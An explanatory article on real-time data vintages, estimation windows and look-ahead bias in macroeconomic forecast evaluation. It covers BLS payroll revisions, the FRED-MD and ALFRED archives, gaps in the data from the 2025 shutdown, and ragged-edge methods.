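# Real-time data vintages and rolling estimation windows in macroeconomic forecast evaluation

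## What data vintages and estimation windows are

Forecast evaluation in macroeconomics measures how well statistical models predict quantities such as employment, inflation and gross domestic product (GDP). A new model has no track record, and waiting ten years for one is rarely practical, so economists test the model on past data. They pick an earlier date, estimate the model on the data up to that date and forecast the next few months or quarters. Then they move forward one period and repeat the process until they have a long list of forecasts to compare with what happened.

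Anyone who runs such a replay has to choose a data vintage, which is a data set exactly as it stood on a given date. Statistical offices revise their figures for years, so the employment series that a researcher downloads today differs from the one a forecaster had in 2007, even for the same months. Croushore and Stark (2001) assembled quarterly vintages of the main US series in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists* so that others could run forecasts on them. In *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, Croushore gives the example of the September 1974 vintage, which holds every series that a person could have looked up that month.

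The researcher also has to choose an estimation window, the stretch of past observations used to estimate the model. The choice of vintage or window can change which model ranks as most accurate.

### Why official figures change after publication

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of the month's change in payroll jobs about three weeks after the period it describes. The estimate comes from a survey of roughly 121,000 businesses and government agencies, many of which answer late. In 2024, about 60 percent of participating employers reported in time for the first estimate, 89 percent in time for the second, a month later, and 91 percent in time for the third, a month after that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025). If the late reporters did more hiring than the early ones, the estimate goes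 up. BLS explains that it publishes before everyone has answered because users want the earliest possible reading of the job market.

New seasonal factors are another cause of revisions. Schools, shops and building sites add and shed workers at the same times every year, so statisticians estimate this pattern and remove it. Each new month of data changes the estimate of the pattern a little, but even a small change can matter because the adjustment is large. In July 2025, the first estimate showed a fall of 1,066,000 jobs before seasonal adjustment and a rise of 73,000 after it. The adjustment added about 1.14 million jobs, so a 5 percent change in it would move the adjusted figure by 57,000, most of the gain that BLS reported.

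Both causes contributed to the best-known recent case. On 1 August 2025, BLS cut its estimate of the job gain for May from 144,000 to 19,000 and for June from 147,000 to 14,000 (*The Employment Situation*, 2025). The revisions removed 258,000 jobs in total, and BLS called them "larger than normal". In early July, BLS had revised the May figure up from 139,000 to 144,000, as part of a combined increase of 16,000 for April and May. In *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning, but not for the reasons*, Michael Horrigan (2025), who worked at BLS for 33 years, finds no change between a first and a second estimate since 2003 larger than the June cut, excluding the pandemic months.

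Late returns change both the raw and the seasonally adjusted figures, so the revision to the raw figures gives a rough measure of how much of the 258,000 came from late returns. Using this method, the FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, attributes 182,000 to late returns and the remaining 76,000 to recalculated seasonal factors. The same method, applied to the monthly figures in the BLS revision table, gives very different splits for May and June. In May, late returns account for only 28,000 of the 125,000, and seasonal factors for 97,000. In June, late returns lowered the figure by 154,000 and seasonal factors raised it by 21,000. This fits Horrigan's remark that most of the change between second and third estimates comes from seasonal factors, because nearly all the returns are in by then.

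Revisions are common, though rarely this large. Since 2003, the first and third estimates have differed by an average of 51,000 jobs in absolute terms. The average net revision is an increase of 8,000 jobs, since upward and downward revisions nearly cancel. In November 2026, BLS (2026) raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000 jobs.

After the third estimate, BLS does not revise a month's figure again until the annual benchmarking, when it replaces the survey's estimate for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records. According to Fett (2015), in *Comparing with the original*, BLS then spreads the discrepancy back over the preceding eleven months and recalculates the months that follow. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports a large benchmark revision in February 2026, which lowered the estimate of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000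 and job growth over 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The seasonally adjusted figures were open to revision back to January 2021, so a month can change again five years after its first release.

GDP has a similar timetable, with two monthly revisions, three annual rounds and an occasional benchmark. Statisticians also express real GDP in the prices of a base year, and when they change the base year, every figure in the series shifts. Clements and Galvão (2019), in *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting*, show US real GDP for the last quarter of 2012 as 13,665 billion dollars in one vintage and 15,540 billion in the next. The figure rose 14 percent because the US statisticians had moved the base year from 2005 to 2009 and widened the definition of investment. Growth rates therefore have to come from a single vintage. A researcher who instead took the first published level for each of the next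 two quarters, 13,750 and 15,649, would compute growth of 13.8 percent in three months, whereas growth within the later vintage was 0.4 percent.

### The table of vintages

The payroll figures can be arranged in a table with a row for each reference month, the month a figure describes, and a column for each publication date. The entries are monthly changes in thousands of jobs, seasonally adjusted, with first releases in bold.

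| Reference month | May 2025 | Jun 2025 | Jul 2025 | Aug 2025 | Sep 2025 | Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | **177** | 147 | 158 | 158 | 158 | 108 |
| May 2025 | | **139** | 144 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | | | **147** | 14 | −13 | −20 |
| July 2025 | | | | **73** | 79 | 64 |
| August 2025 | | | | | **22** | −70 |

The table skips the releases between September 2025 and February 2026, in which July moved to 72 and August to −4 and then −26.

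Each column is a vintage. The July 2025 column contains the data available to a forecaster on the day of that release, which showed three steady months of about 150,000 new jobs each. The next column, from four weeks later, shows that job growth had nearly stopped in May.

Each row shows how the estimate for one month changed across vintages. For June 2025, the first estimate showed a good gain in jobs, a later one showed little change, and the last showed a loss. The April estimate stays at 158 from the July vintage to the September vintage because BLS had no more revisions scheduled for it until the benchmark.

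The diagonal holds the first releases: 177, 139, 147, 73, 22. No forecaster ever had this series as a data set, because on any given date only the newest figure is a first release and the older ones have been revised at least once. Clements and Galvão describe this as data of varying maturity. A model estimated on a column therefore mixes revised figures with unrevised ones. Whether that does harm depends partly on whether revisions add news or only remove noise from the first figure.

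Fett shows the bureau's own version of the table, with months across the top and publications down the side. Archives such as FRED-MD, a monthly file of more than a hundred US series, store each column in a separate file.

### Replaying a forecast

Economists call the replay a simulated out-of-sample exercise. "Out-of-sample" means that the observation being forecast was not used to estimate the model. The forecast origin is the date at which the forecaster makes the forecast or, in a simulation, is assumed to make it. The horizon, written h, is the number of periods from the origin to the period being forecast, so a forecast made in July for October has h = 3 in monthly data.

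Suppose that on 3 July 2025 a forecaster wants to predict the job gain for August, one month ahead, with a crude model that averages the last three published months. The July column gives a forecast of (158 + 144 + 147) / 3, or about 150. The first release for August was 22, so the forecast was about 128 too high.

Suppose a researcher replays this forecast in 2026 the easy way, by taking the February 2026 vintage, deleting everything after June 2025 and running the same model. The average is now (108 + 13 − 20) / 3, or about 34, so the miss shrinks to 12 and the crude model looks remarkably good. But nobody could have made that forecast in July 2025, because the weak figures for May and June did not yet exist. Accuracy that comes from information the forecaster did not have is called look-ahead bias. Scoring against the February 2026 figure of −70 instead increases the miss to 220 for the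 original forecast and 104 for the replay, so the replay still looks much more accurate.

The example uses an exceptional pair of months, and the effect may be far smaller over hundreds of forecasts. Revised data also leave the ranking of two models unchanged if they overstate both models' accuracy equally, but they can distort it if one model relies more heavily on figures that later changed.

### Rolling, expanding and once-only estimation

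At each new origin, the researcher has one more observation and must decide what to do with the old ones. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, set out the three usual schemes. An expanding window, which they and many others call recursive, keeps every observation, so the sample grows at each step. A rolling window keeps the most recent R observations and drops the oldest whenever a new one arrives. In the scheme they call fixed, the researcher estimates the model once, on the first R observations, and uses those coefficients for every forecast.

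This example has ten observations, with R = 6 and h = 1, which leaves four to forecast. To keep the arithmetic short, the model is the plain average of the observations in its window. The first six observations equal 2 and the last four equal 8. Each cell below gives the observations in the window and the resulting forecast.

| Observation forecast | Expanding | Rolling, R = 6 | Once-only |
|---|---|---|---|
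| 7 | 1–6: 2.00 | 1–6: 2.00 | 1–6: 2.00 |
| 8 | 1–7: 2.86 | 2–7: 3.00 | 1–6: 2.00 |
| 9 | 1–8: 3.50 | 3–8: 4.00 | 1–6: 2.00 |
| 10 | 1–9: 4.00 | 4–9: 5.00 | 1–6: 2.00 |

None of the three schemes predicts the jump. The rolling average then climbs fastest, because each step replaces an old 2 with a new 8. The expanding average climbs more slowly because it keeps the 2s. Regression coefficients estimated under these schemes respond in the same way.

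### Scoring the forecasts

The usual score is the root mean squared forecast error, or RMSFE. With P forecasts and errors e₁ to e_P, each the actual value minus the forecast,

RMSFE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_P²) / P].

The rolling forecasts above have errors of 6, 5, 4 and 3. Their squares are 36, 25, 16 and 9, which average 21.5, so the root mean squared error is 4.64. It is 4.97 for the expanding window and 6.00 for the once-only scheme. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones that add up to the same total, which matters a lot in samples that contain a recession.

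An RMSFE is in the units of the series, so 4.64 could be good or bad depending on the series. Economists therefore divide it by the RMSFE of a simple benchmark over the same periods. A ratio below one means that the model is more accurate than the benchmark. Two common benchmarks are the random walk and the first-order autoregression, or AR(1). The random walk forecasts that the next value will equal the last observation. The AR(1) forecasts the next value as c + φy, where y is the last observation and the researcher estimates the constant c and the slope φ from past data. If φ is zero, the forecast is a constant, and if φ is one and c is zero, the AR(1) becomes the random walk.

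In the example, the random walk benchmark forecasts 2, 8, 8 and 8. Its errors are 6, 0, 0 and 0, so its RMSFE is √(36/4) = 3. The ratio for the rolling average is 4.64 / 3 = 1.55, which means its RMSFE is 55% higher than the benchmark's.

Now change the story after observation 7. The 8 was a one-off, and observations 8, 9 and 10 go back to 2.

| Forecast | RMSFE, jump lasts | Ratio to random walk | RMSFE, jump reverses | Ratio to random walk |
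|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling average | 4.64 | 1.55 | 3.12 | 0.74 |
| Expanding average | 4.97 | 1.66 | 3.07 | 0.72 |
| Once-only average | 6.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.71 |
| Random walk | 3.00 | 1.00 | 4.24 | 1.00 |

The ranking reverses, with the random walk falling from first to last and the once-only average rising from last to first. A short window makes forecasts more accurate when the change is permanent and less accurate when it is temporary, but a forecaster at observation 7 has the same seven numbers in both cases and cannot tell which kind of change is happening.

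The choice of benchmark affects how the error ratio changes with the estimation window and with data revisions. A random walk has no coefficients to estimate, so changing the window doesn't change its forecasts, and the ratio changes only if the model's forecasts do. The forecasts of an AR(1) re-estimated on the same window as the model also change, so the ratio can fall just because the benchmark got worse. Revisions affect both benchmarks. The random walk forecast depends entirely on the latest figure in the vintage, which is also the least revised. For a forecaster in July 2025, that was June's figure of 147, which is −20 in the February 2026 vintage.

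A published ratio of, say, 0.92 therefore depends on the model, the column of the table (the data vintage), and the stretch of rows used within it (the estimation window). To judge the ratio, a reader has to ask what the forecaster knew at each forecast origin and how much of the past the model should use.

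## Obtaining real-time data from FRED-MD and other archives

Replaying forecasts in real time requires one data vintage for each forecast origin, and many forecasting models now use a hundred or more series at once. Before 2015, economists often got US panels of that size from a commercial supplier, Global Insight, whose licence barred them from sharing the data. As a result, other researchers often could not get the data they needed to check published results.

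*FRED-MD* (McCracken and Ng, 2015) introduced a free replacement for the panels of economic series that James Stock and Mark Watson had compiled since 1996. Michael McCracken of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis and Serena Ng of Columbia University built the dataset with the staff who run FRED, the bank's public database. They followed the coverage of the earlier panels so that new results could be compared with old ones. The dataset had 134 monthly US series, most starting in January 1959.

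### What a monthly file contains

FRED-MD comes as one CSV file per month. The first row holds the short names of the series, such as PAYEMS for payroll employment, and the second holds a transformation code for each series. Every later row is a reference month. A program that doesn't remove the row of codes will treat it as an extra month of data. The August 2025 file, which *Hessian Rank Constraint for Learning Structure of Nonlinear Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses, covers January 1959 to July 2025.

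In FRED-MD, an x at the end of a series name means the series differs from the one in FRED. OILPRICEx, for example, joins a discontinued oil price series to another that starts in 1986. In the first version of FRED-MD, 19 of the 134 series needed adjustments.

The table shows how the 126 series in the 2026 files divide into eight groups, with one example from each. The codes come from the column list in macroforecast's *FRED-MD* (2026), the documentation of a forecasting package.

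| Group | Series | Example | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and income | 16 | Industrial production | 5 |
| Labor market | 31 | Payroll employment | 5 |
| Housing | 10 | Housing starts | 4 |
| Consumption, orders and inventories | 10 | Retail sales | 5 |
| Money and credit | 13 | M2 money stock | 6 |
| Interest and exchange rates | 22 | Federal funds rate | 2 |
| Prices | 20 | Consumer price index (CPI) | 6 |
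| Stock market | 4 | S&P 500 | 5 |

The file holds untransformed figures. Each series has a code for the transformation McCracken and Ng suggest to make it stationary, meaning roughly that its average and variability stay the same over time. Code 1 leaves the series unchanged, 2 takes the change from the previous month, and 3 takes the change in that change. Codes 4, 5 and 6 do the same to the logarithm of the series. Code 7 takes the change in the simple growth rate.

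The CPI has code 6. Suppose the index is 320.0, 320.8 and 321.4 in three successive months. The changes in its logarithm are 0.00250 and 0.00187, so monthly inflation was 0.25 percent and then 0.19 percent. The transformed value for the third month is the change in that rate, −0.06 percentage points. The transformed series shows whether inflation is speeding up or slowing down, but not how high it is. Each value requires three months of data, so the first two months of the sample have no transformed value.

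The standard transformation codes are open to dispute. In *FRED-QD*, McCracken and Ng (2021) compared them with codes chosen by unit root tests, which check whether a series tends to return to a stable average or trend. They forecast with factors, a few series that summarize how the whole panel moves together. Factors built with the test-based codes usually gave better forecasts of price series, while the standard codes more often did better for real and financial series. Two researchers using the same vintage can therefore rank models differently because they transformed the data differently.

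### Which vintages exist and how they differ

The FRED-MD archive starts with the August 1999 vintage. The St. Louis Fed's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page offers the vintages up to December 2024 in two zip files and later ones individually. Each file is named for the month of its vintage, not for the last month of data it contains. For example, *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) notes that the CPI series in the January 2021 file ends in December 2020.

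McCracken and Ng began FRED-MD about a year before they published it, so nobody could have saved one of its files in 1999. Someone must have assembled the pre-launch files later from older records, but the bank's download page does not explain how. The most likely source is ALFRED, the bank's archive of earlier FRED figures. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) retrain a forecasting model on successive vintages and describe the FRED-MD files as snapshots from ALFRED.

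A reconstruction can include only series whose old figures survive, which may be why the August 1999 vintage has just 112 series. The selection also involves some hindsight, since McCracken and Ng chose the series in 2014 and 2015. That hindsight is probably mild, because they copied the coverage of panels that forecasters were using years earlier.

The table shows the panel's size from that point on. The changes after April 2015 come from the St. Louis Fed's log, *Changes to FRED-MD*, and adding and subtracting these changes gives the totals.

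| Vintage | Change | Series |
|---|---|---|
| August 1999 | First vintage | 112 |
| April 2015 | McCracken and Ng's published list | 134 |
| September 2015 | Stock market volatility index added | 135 |
| June 2016 | Seven purchasing managers' series removed | 128 |
| August 2021 | One measure of the money stock removed | 127 |
| April 2024 | S&P industrial share index removed | 126 |

The total of 126 matches Carriero and colleagues' count for December 2024. The largest loss came in June 2016, after the Institute for Supply Management, which surveys purchasing managers, asked FRED to remove all its series. In McCracken and Ng's 2015 analysis, three of the ten series most closely tied to the panel's main factor came from this survey. A factor model run on vintages from before and after June 2016 therefore loses some of its most informative inputs partway through, for a reason unrelated to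 the economy.

The count also misses changes in what a variable's name refers to. Since September 2017, the help-wanted index has used job vacancies from a government survey for months from December 2000 onward. The August and September 2017 files therefore have different variables in the same column.

Some entries in the log record corrections of mistakes. Before August 2015, the files gave initial claims for unemployment benefits without seasonal adjustment, and before April 2017 they did the same for two CPI series. A model estimated on the older files is therefore fitted to data with seasonal swings that should have been removed. Forecasters at the time did not face this problem, which comes from the archive, so a replay using the older files would misrepresent the conditions they worked under.

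The bank has also changed archived files after releasing them. It left the latest corporate bond yields out of the November 2016 vintage while it negotiated with Moody's, then restored them in March 2017 and corrected the four preceding vintages. In April 2024, it removed the S&P industrial index from every vintage, so someone who downloaded the May 2016 file in 2023 has one more series than someone who downloads it today. Researchers who want others to reproduce their results should keep the files they used and record when they downloaded them.

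### The current file and the archived files

The download page also has a link named "current", which always leads to the newest file. McCracken and Ng present FRED-MD as a way to spare researchers the work of handling data changes and revisions. The current file does this because the bank's staff have already incorporated revised figures, replaced discontinued series and joined old definitions to new ones.

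None of this prevents look-ahead bias, because the current file contains every revision made up to the day of the download. Deleting the rows after the forecast origin gives only a revised-data exercise, since the remaining rows still contain later revisions, as in the easy replay of the payroll forecast.

A real-time exercise requires the archived file for each forecast origin. For ten years of monthly forecasts, the researcher transforms the series, estimates the model and stores the forecast separately for each of 120 files. Only the actual values used to score the forecasts may come from a later file.

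Studies that use a single late file can at least disclose this. *HouseholdBench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict household behaviour, takes its macroeconomic series from the July 2026 file of FRED-QD, the quarterly version of FRED-MD, and uses only quarters completed before each survey. It warns that the series include later revisions and are not historical vintages.

Archived files also have a limit, because each captures the data as they stood on a single day. McCracken and Ng explain that the bank creates FRED-QD on the last business day of each month, and the contents of the FRED-MD files are consistent with the same schedule. In July 2025, BLS published the June jobs report on the 3rd and the June CPI on the 15th, and both are in the July file. A forecast simulated as of 3 July with this file would therefore use the CPI twelve days before its release. The June file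 contains neither release, so a forecast using it would omit the jobs report, which was available on 3 July.

Setting every origin at the end of the month avoids the problem. But a monthly file cannot show how a forecast should have changed after each release, or which of two figures came first. If an agency revises a figure twice in one month, only the second revision appears. To study changes within a month, researchers need an archive that records the day of each release.

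### ALFRED and the as-of query

When FRED updates a series, ALFRED keeps the previous version, as the FRED Blog explains. Each stored value has two dates, the first and last day on which it was the current figure. The table below shows the records for the job gains of June and July 2025, in thousands. ALFRED stores the total number of jobs, but the table gives monthly changes for readability.

| Reference month | Current from | Current until | Job gain |
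|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 | 147 |
| June 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 14 |
| June 2025 | 5 September 2025 | Benchmark of February 2026 | −13 |
| June 2025 | Benchmark of February 2026 | Next revision | −20 |
| July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 73 |

An as-of query picks out the figures that were current on a chosen day. Under the rule in Ahmed's (2026) *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, a query for forecast origin o keeps a value if v ≤ o ≤ u, where v is the first day the value was current and u is the last. For an origin of 15 August 2025, the query keeps each value that became current on or before that day and remained current through at least that day.

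1. Request PAYEMS from FRED's programming interface, and state the historical dates for which you want values. A range that covers the whole archive returns every version of every month.
2. Apply the rule. For June, the first record ended on 31 July and the third began on 5 September, so only the second remains, with a gain of 14. For July, the value is 73.
3. Check that each reference month has at most one value. Two would mean that the records overlap.
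4. Calculate growth rates and other transformations from these values alone. The June gain is the number of jobs in June minus the number in May, both as they stood on 15 August.

If the request in the first step contains no historical dates, FRED uses today's date and returns today's figures. After the February 2026 benchmark, such a request returns −20 for June. The mistake is easy to miss because the output has the same months and format as the correct answer. Limiting the request to reference months up to July 2025 does not help, because that limit applies to the months the data describe, not to their publication dates.

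Ahmed also warns against assuming that the oldest value in the archive is the first release. A series may have entered ALFRED after years of revisions, and requesting the earliest possible date can't recover releases that the archive doesn't hold. For September 2017, when two hurricanes had disrupted employment, BLS first reported a loss of 33,000 jobs, but its next two estimates showed gains of up to 38,000, according to the FRED Blog. If an archive began with the third estimate, its oldest value would show a gain instead of the loss first reported. An archive start date years after the reference month is a clear warning that the oldest value may not be the first release.

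ALFRED also records the date of each release but not the time. A figure published at 8:30 a.m. counts as known for the whole day, so the query fits a forecast made that evening but not one made before the release. Ahmed suggests repeating the exercise with every figure delayed by one business day to see whether same-day releases affect the result.

ALFRED gives exact dates, but the user has to assemble the panel, including the joined series that FRED-MD supplies ready-made. Software can fetch the vintages of a series directly, such as the R package documented in Kleen's *Downloading Time Series from ALFRED Database for Various Vintages*. For a large monthly panel with forecast origins at the end of the month, FRED-MD is much less work.

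### Other archives

The main alternatives differ in how far back their vintages go, which limits the period that a real-time exercise can cover.

| Archive | Coverage | Vintages | First vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED-MD | 126 monthly US series | Monthly | August 1999 |
| FRED-QD | About 245 quarterly US series | Monthly | May 2018 |
| ALFRED | Series in FRED, mostly US | At each update | Differs by series |
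| Philadelphia Fed | Main US aggregates | Quarterly, some monthly | November 1965 |
| OECD | Main indicators for member and some other countries | Monthly | February 1999 |
| European Central Bank | Euro area series | Monthly | January 2001 |

The Philadelphia Fed's data set, which Croushore and Stark built, has by far the longest run of vintages, so it is the natural choice for GDP and its components, or for any comparison that includes the recessions of the 1970s and 1980s. The quarterly vintages generally contain the first estimate of GDP for the previous quarter, and the monthly ones also capture the second and third estimates. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) dates the quarterly vintages from 1947, but that is when the data begin, not when the first vintage appeared. The two dates are easy to confuse in any archive. FRED-MD, for example, has data from 1959 but no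 vintage from before 1999.

FRED-QD includes GDP and other quarterly national accounts series, which FRED-MD lacks. It began with 248 series in 14 groups, and the August 2023 vintage has 245, according to *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (2025). Its files resemble those of FRED-MD, with an extra row that marks the series in the bank's factor model. A new quarter first appears one month after it ends, and later vintages add the missing values. For example, the second quarter of 2019 was missing 41 values in the July vintage, 18 in August and none in September. The archive starts in May 2018, so it cannot support a real-time exercise on the 2008 recession.

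Outside the United States, the OECD's archive is the most useful for comparing countries because it holds similar indicators for each. The European Central Bank's archive covers the euro area in more detail. Neither archive goes back before 1999, so real-time tests that use them cover few recessions. In 2018, Fortin-Gagnon and colleagues introduced a Canadian database inspired by FRED-MD.

### The missing figures of October 2025

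The US government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025, and the statistical agencies stopped collecting and publishing much of their data. BLS published the September jobs report on 20 November instead of 3 October. It held back the October payroll figures for the November report, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, and did the same with October producer prices, according to PYMNTS's *BLS to Include October PPI Data in November PPI Release*.

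Other figures will never exist. O'Trakoun (2025) explains in *Phantom Figures* that BLS cancelled the October CPI and did not carry out the household survey behind the unemployment rate, which it will not conduct retroactively. An earlier shutdown, from December 2018 to January 2019, mainly caused delays. The January 2019 vintage of FRED-QD lacked 87 figures for the previous quarter instead of the usual 40 or so, and agencies published many of them later.

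FRED leaves a cell blank when the source reports no value, and its staff do not estimate one, according to the FRED Blog's *A blank space* (2026). FRED-MD does the same. In *Deep-π*, Montes-Galdón (2026) found that 21 series in the September 2026 vintage had no value for October 2025. That count is consistent with the ten CPI series, the nine household survey series and two series that depend on them: the ratio of job vacancies to unemployed people and the inflation-adjusted money stock.

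A single missing value can turn into two or three when a researcher applies the transformation codes. Code 5 leaves both October and November missing, because both growth rates need the October figure. Code 6, which applies to the CPI, leaves December missing as well. Researchers who need a panel without gaps may have to end their sample early. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) uses the longest complete panel from the June 2026 vintage, which has 119 series and stops at September 2025.

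Montes-Galdón instead fills the gap by interpolation, splitting the change between September and November evenly over the two months. This avoids a break in the sample, but it makes inflation equal in October and November, so the code 6 value for November is exactly zero. Interpolation also requires the November CPI, which BLS published on 18 December. If a researcher fills the gap in a later file and then cuts the file off at October, the October value contains information from November.

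The Cleveland Fed had to fill the same gap for its monthly inflation forecasts. The December release gave the November CPI level but no monthly inflation rate for October or November. According to the Cleveland Fed's *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI* (2025), the bank used its own forecasting model to generate a rate for October.

Late figures are harder to notice than missing ones. A file from 2026 lists the payroll figures for September and October 2025 in their usual rows, with no sign that BLS published them late. Only the archived files show that a forecaster at the end of October 2025 had no payroll figure later than August's.

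## Building each forecast from what was known at the time

An archived file determines which figures a simulated forecaster can use, but the program that turns the file into a forecast can still let in later information. This can happen because most of the program's steps estimate something, such as a mean, a set of weights or a number of lags. The program therefore has to repeat the whole calculation at every forecast origin, using only the file for that origin.

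In *Corrigendum*, Bianchi, Büchner and colleagues (2021) reran a published study of bond returns after correcting its use of information that was not available at the forecast date. The correction lowered the out-of-sample R², which measures how far a model's squared errors fall below a benchmark's, but the returns remained significantly predictable.

### One origin, step by step

Suppose a researcher simulates a forecast of US industrial production made at the end of June 2024. The June 2024 FRED-MD file ends in May. The researcher summarizes the file's series in a few factors, as McCracken and Ng do, and regresses future production growth on those factors.

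1. Load the file for the origin. Loading the current file once and cutting it off at each origin lets in every later revision.
2. Apply the release delays. Find the last month that each series had reached by the origin, and blank out anything published afterwards. A full-length file has figures in these cells, such as business inventories for May 2024, which came out in July.
3. Transform the series. A growth rate uses only current and earlier months, so computing it once on a single file adds no new leak. Removing a smooth trend does, because later months help to determine the trend.
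4. Fill or drop the missing ends, and remove outliers. On the full sample, later figures influence both. McCracken and Ng delete values more than ten interquartile ranges from a series' median (the interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the values), and both measures change as data arrive.
5. Standardise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Full-sample values of these measure each month against an average that nobody knew yet.
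6. Extract the factors. Full-sample weights reflect the way series moved together after the origin.
7. Tune the model by choosing the number of factors, the lags and any penalties. Doing this once on all the data selects the settings that suit the period being forecast.
8. Estimate the regression. A full-sample regression includes outcomes from after the origin, possibly even the one it is supposed to predict.
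9. Forecast, and convert the result to a level if necessary. Converting every forecast with the latest file puts a revised starting level into each one.
10. Store the forecast with its origin, target month and file name. Replacing stored forecasts after scoring them lets the outcomes choose the forecasts.
11. Move on to the July file and start again at step 1. Adding July's newest row to the June panel would mix two vintages.

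### Which past outcomes the model can learn from

A direct forecast comes from a regression of the outcome h months ahead on today's predictors:

y(s + h) = α + βx(s) + error.

The researcher estimates α and β from pairs of past predictors and outcomes. With h = 12 and data to May 2024, the last usable pair is the predictors from May 2023 and the outcome from May 2024. The researcher then puts the May 2024 predictors into the estimated equation to forecast the outcome for May 2025.

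| Predictors | Outcome | Status at the end of June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | April 2024 | Usable for estimation |
| May 2023 | May 2024 | Last usable pair |
| June 2023 | June 2024 | Outcome unknown |
| April 2024 | April 2025 | Outcome unknown |
| May 2024 | May 2025 | The forecast |

The usual mistake is to add a column with each row's outcome twelve months later, fill it from a full-length file, and estimate the model on every row before May 2024. The eleven rows from June 2023 to April 2024 then contain outcomes from June 2024 to April 2025, after the forecast origin. The mistake is easy to miss because the row dates themselves all precede the origin.

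Suppose a model forecasts the average of the outcomes in its estimation window, and the outcome was 4 percent in every month up to May 2024 and 2 percent in every month after it. Using only outcomes up to May 2024, the model forecasts 4 percent, which is 2 points too high. If the window is instead the last 22 rows before May 2024, 11 of them contain later outcomes, so the forecast falls to 3 percent and the error halves. With a window of 220 rows, the same 11 rows lower the forecast only to 3.9 percent. In this example, the mistake makes the short window look better than the long one because a larger share of its data comes from the future.

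The mistake lets in h − 1 later outcomes. It has no effect at h = 1 and gets worse at longer horizons, so testing the program on one-month forecasts won't reveal it.

Many studies forecast an average over the whole horizon. For industrial production, McCracken and Ng forecast (1200/h) × ln(IP(s + h)/IP(s)), the average annualised growth over h months. For the pair that starts in June 2023, the forecaster knows eleven of the twelve months of growth but has to leave the pair out because the last month is missing.

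The outcome must also have been published by the origin. Under Ahmed's rule, a first release is usable if it came out on or before the origin, and a figure defined as the value 180 days after release is usable only once those 180 days have passed. For a model trained on the 180-day figures, the last usable pair would therefore be six months earlier, linking November 2022 to November 2023.

Researchers also count the horizon from different months. Here h runs from the last month of data, May, so h = 12 means May 2025, which is eleven months after the forecaster makes the forecast in June. Carriero and colleagues count from the month of the vintage, so their h = 12 forecast from the same file would be for June 2025. Twelve-month results in two papers may therefore be for different months.

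### The uneven end of the data

Agencies publish at different speeds, so some series in a vintage end earlier than others. Economists call this the ragged edge. In the April 2015 FRED-MD file, 12 of the 134 series had missing values at the end.

Forecasters sometimes had access to figures that are missing from the archived files. Since January 2016, FRED-MD has left out the latest value of the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index because of an agreement with the source, according to the St. Louis Fed's change log. Forecasters could still get the figure from the university. For this series, a simulation based on the archived files therefore uses less information than real forecasters had.

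The table compares the main treatments for a series that ends in April when the rest of the panel reaches May.

| Treatment | Value used for May | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Carry forward | April's value | Misses any change in May |
| Shift the series | April's value, with the whole history moved by a month | Relations between series depend on publication delays |
| Fill from factors | An estimate based on the series that have May values | Ignores how the factors move over time |
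| State-space model | An estimate based on those series and on the factors' past movements | Needs a model of the factors' movements |
| Exclude | None | Loses a series or the latest month |

The effect of carrying a value forward depends on whether the researcher does it before or after transforming the series. Suppose monthly inflation was 0.3 percent in March and 0.2 percent in April. Carrying the April price index into May implies zero inflation in May, while carrying the April inflation rate forward implies 0.2 percent. Under FRED-MD's code 6, the April value is the change in inflation, −0.1 percentage points, and carrying that forward implies that inflation falls again, to 0.1 percent.

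The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) carried earlier prices forward when the federal government shutdown prevented it from collecting data for October 2025. It used September's prices for most goods and services and April's figures for rents, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. BLS warns that this may understate inflation when prices are generally rising. It surveys each group of rented homes every six months, so the effect on rents lasted until it surveyed the October group again in April 2026.

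For seasonal adjustment, BLS instead filled the October gap with the geometric mean of the September and November indexes. Interpolation needs the later value, so this method works only for forecast origins after the November release. The program therefore has to fill the gap again at each origin.

*Factor-MIDAS for Now- and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data* (Marcellino and Schumacher, 2007) compares three of the treatments in the table: shifting, filling from factors and a state-space model. If a series is k months late, shifting puts its value for month T − k in the row for month T and moves all its earlier values forward by k months too. This is simple, but it makes the estimated relations between series depend on the publication calendar. At the end of October 2025, for example, CPI data ran through September but payroll data only through August. Shifting would have paired each month's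 CPI with the previous month's payrolls back to 1959, although in most years both series would have run through September by then.

Filling missing values from factors uses the iterative expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. In McCracken and Ng's version, each missing value starts at the series' mean, which is zero after standardisation. The program estimates the factors and each series' loadings, which measure how strongly the series moves with each factor. It then replaces each missing value with the one implied by the factors and loadings, recalculates the means and standard deviations, and repeats until the factors stop changing. Suppose there is one factor, equal to −1.2 in May, and the late series has a loading of 0.7, a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The standardised estimate is 0.7 × (−1.2) = −0.84, so the filled value is −0.84 × 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.22.

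A state-space model adds an equation for how the factors move from month to month. In the version that Marcellino and Schumacher use, the researcher estimates the coefficients on the part of the panel without gaps. The Kalman filter then predicts the latest factors from their past and corrects the prediction with whatever series have arrived. The Kalman smoother also uses later months to improve the estimates for earlier ones. Smoothing is legitimate within a single vintage, but smoothing the full sample once would let later data affect every past factor estimate.

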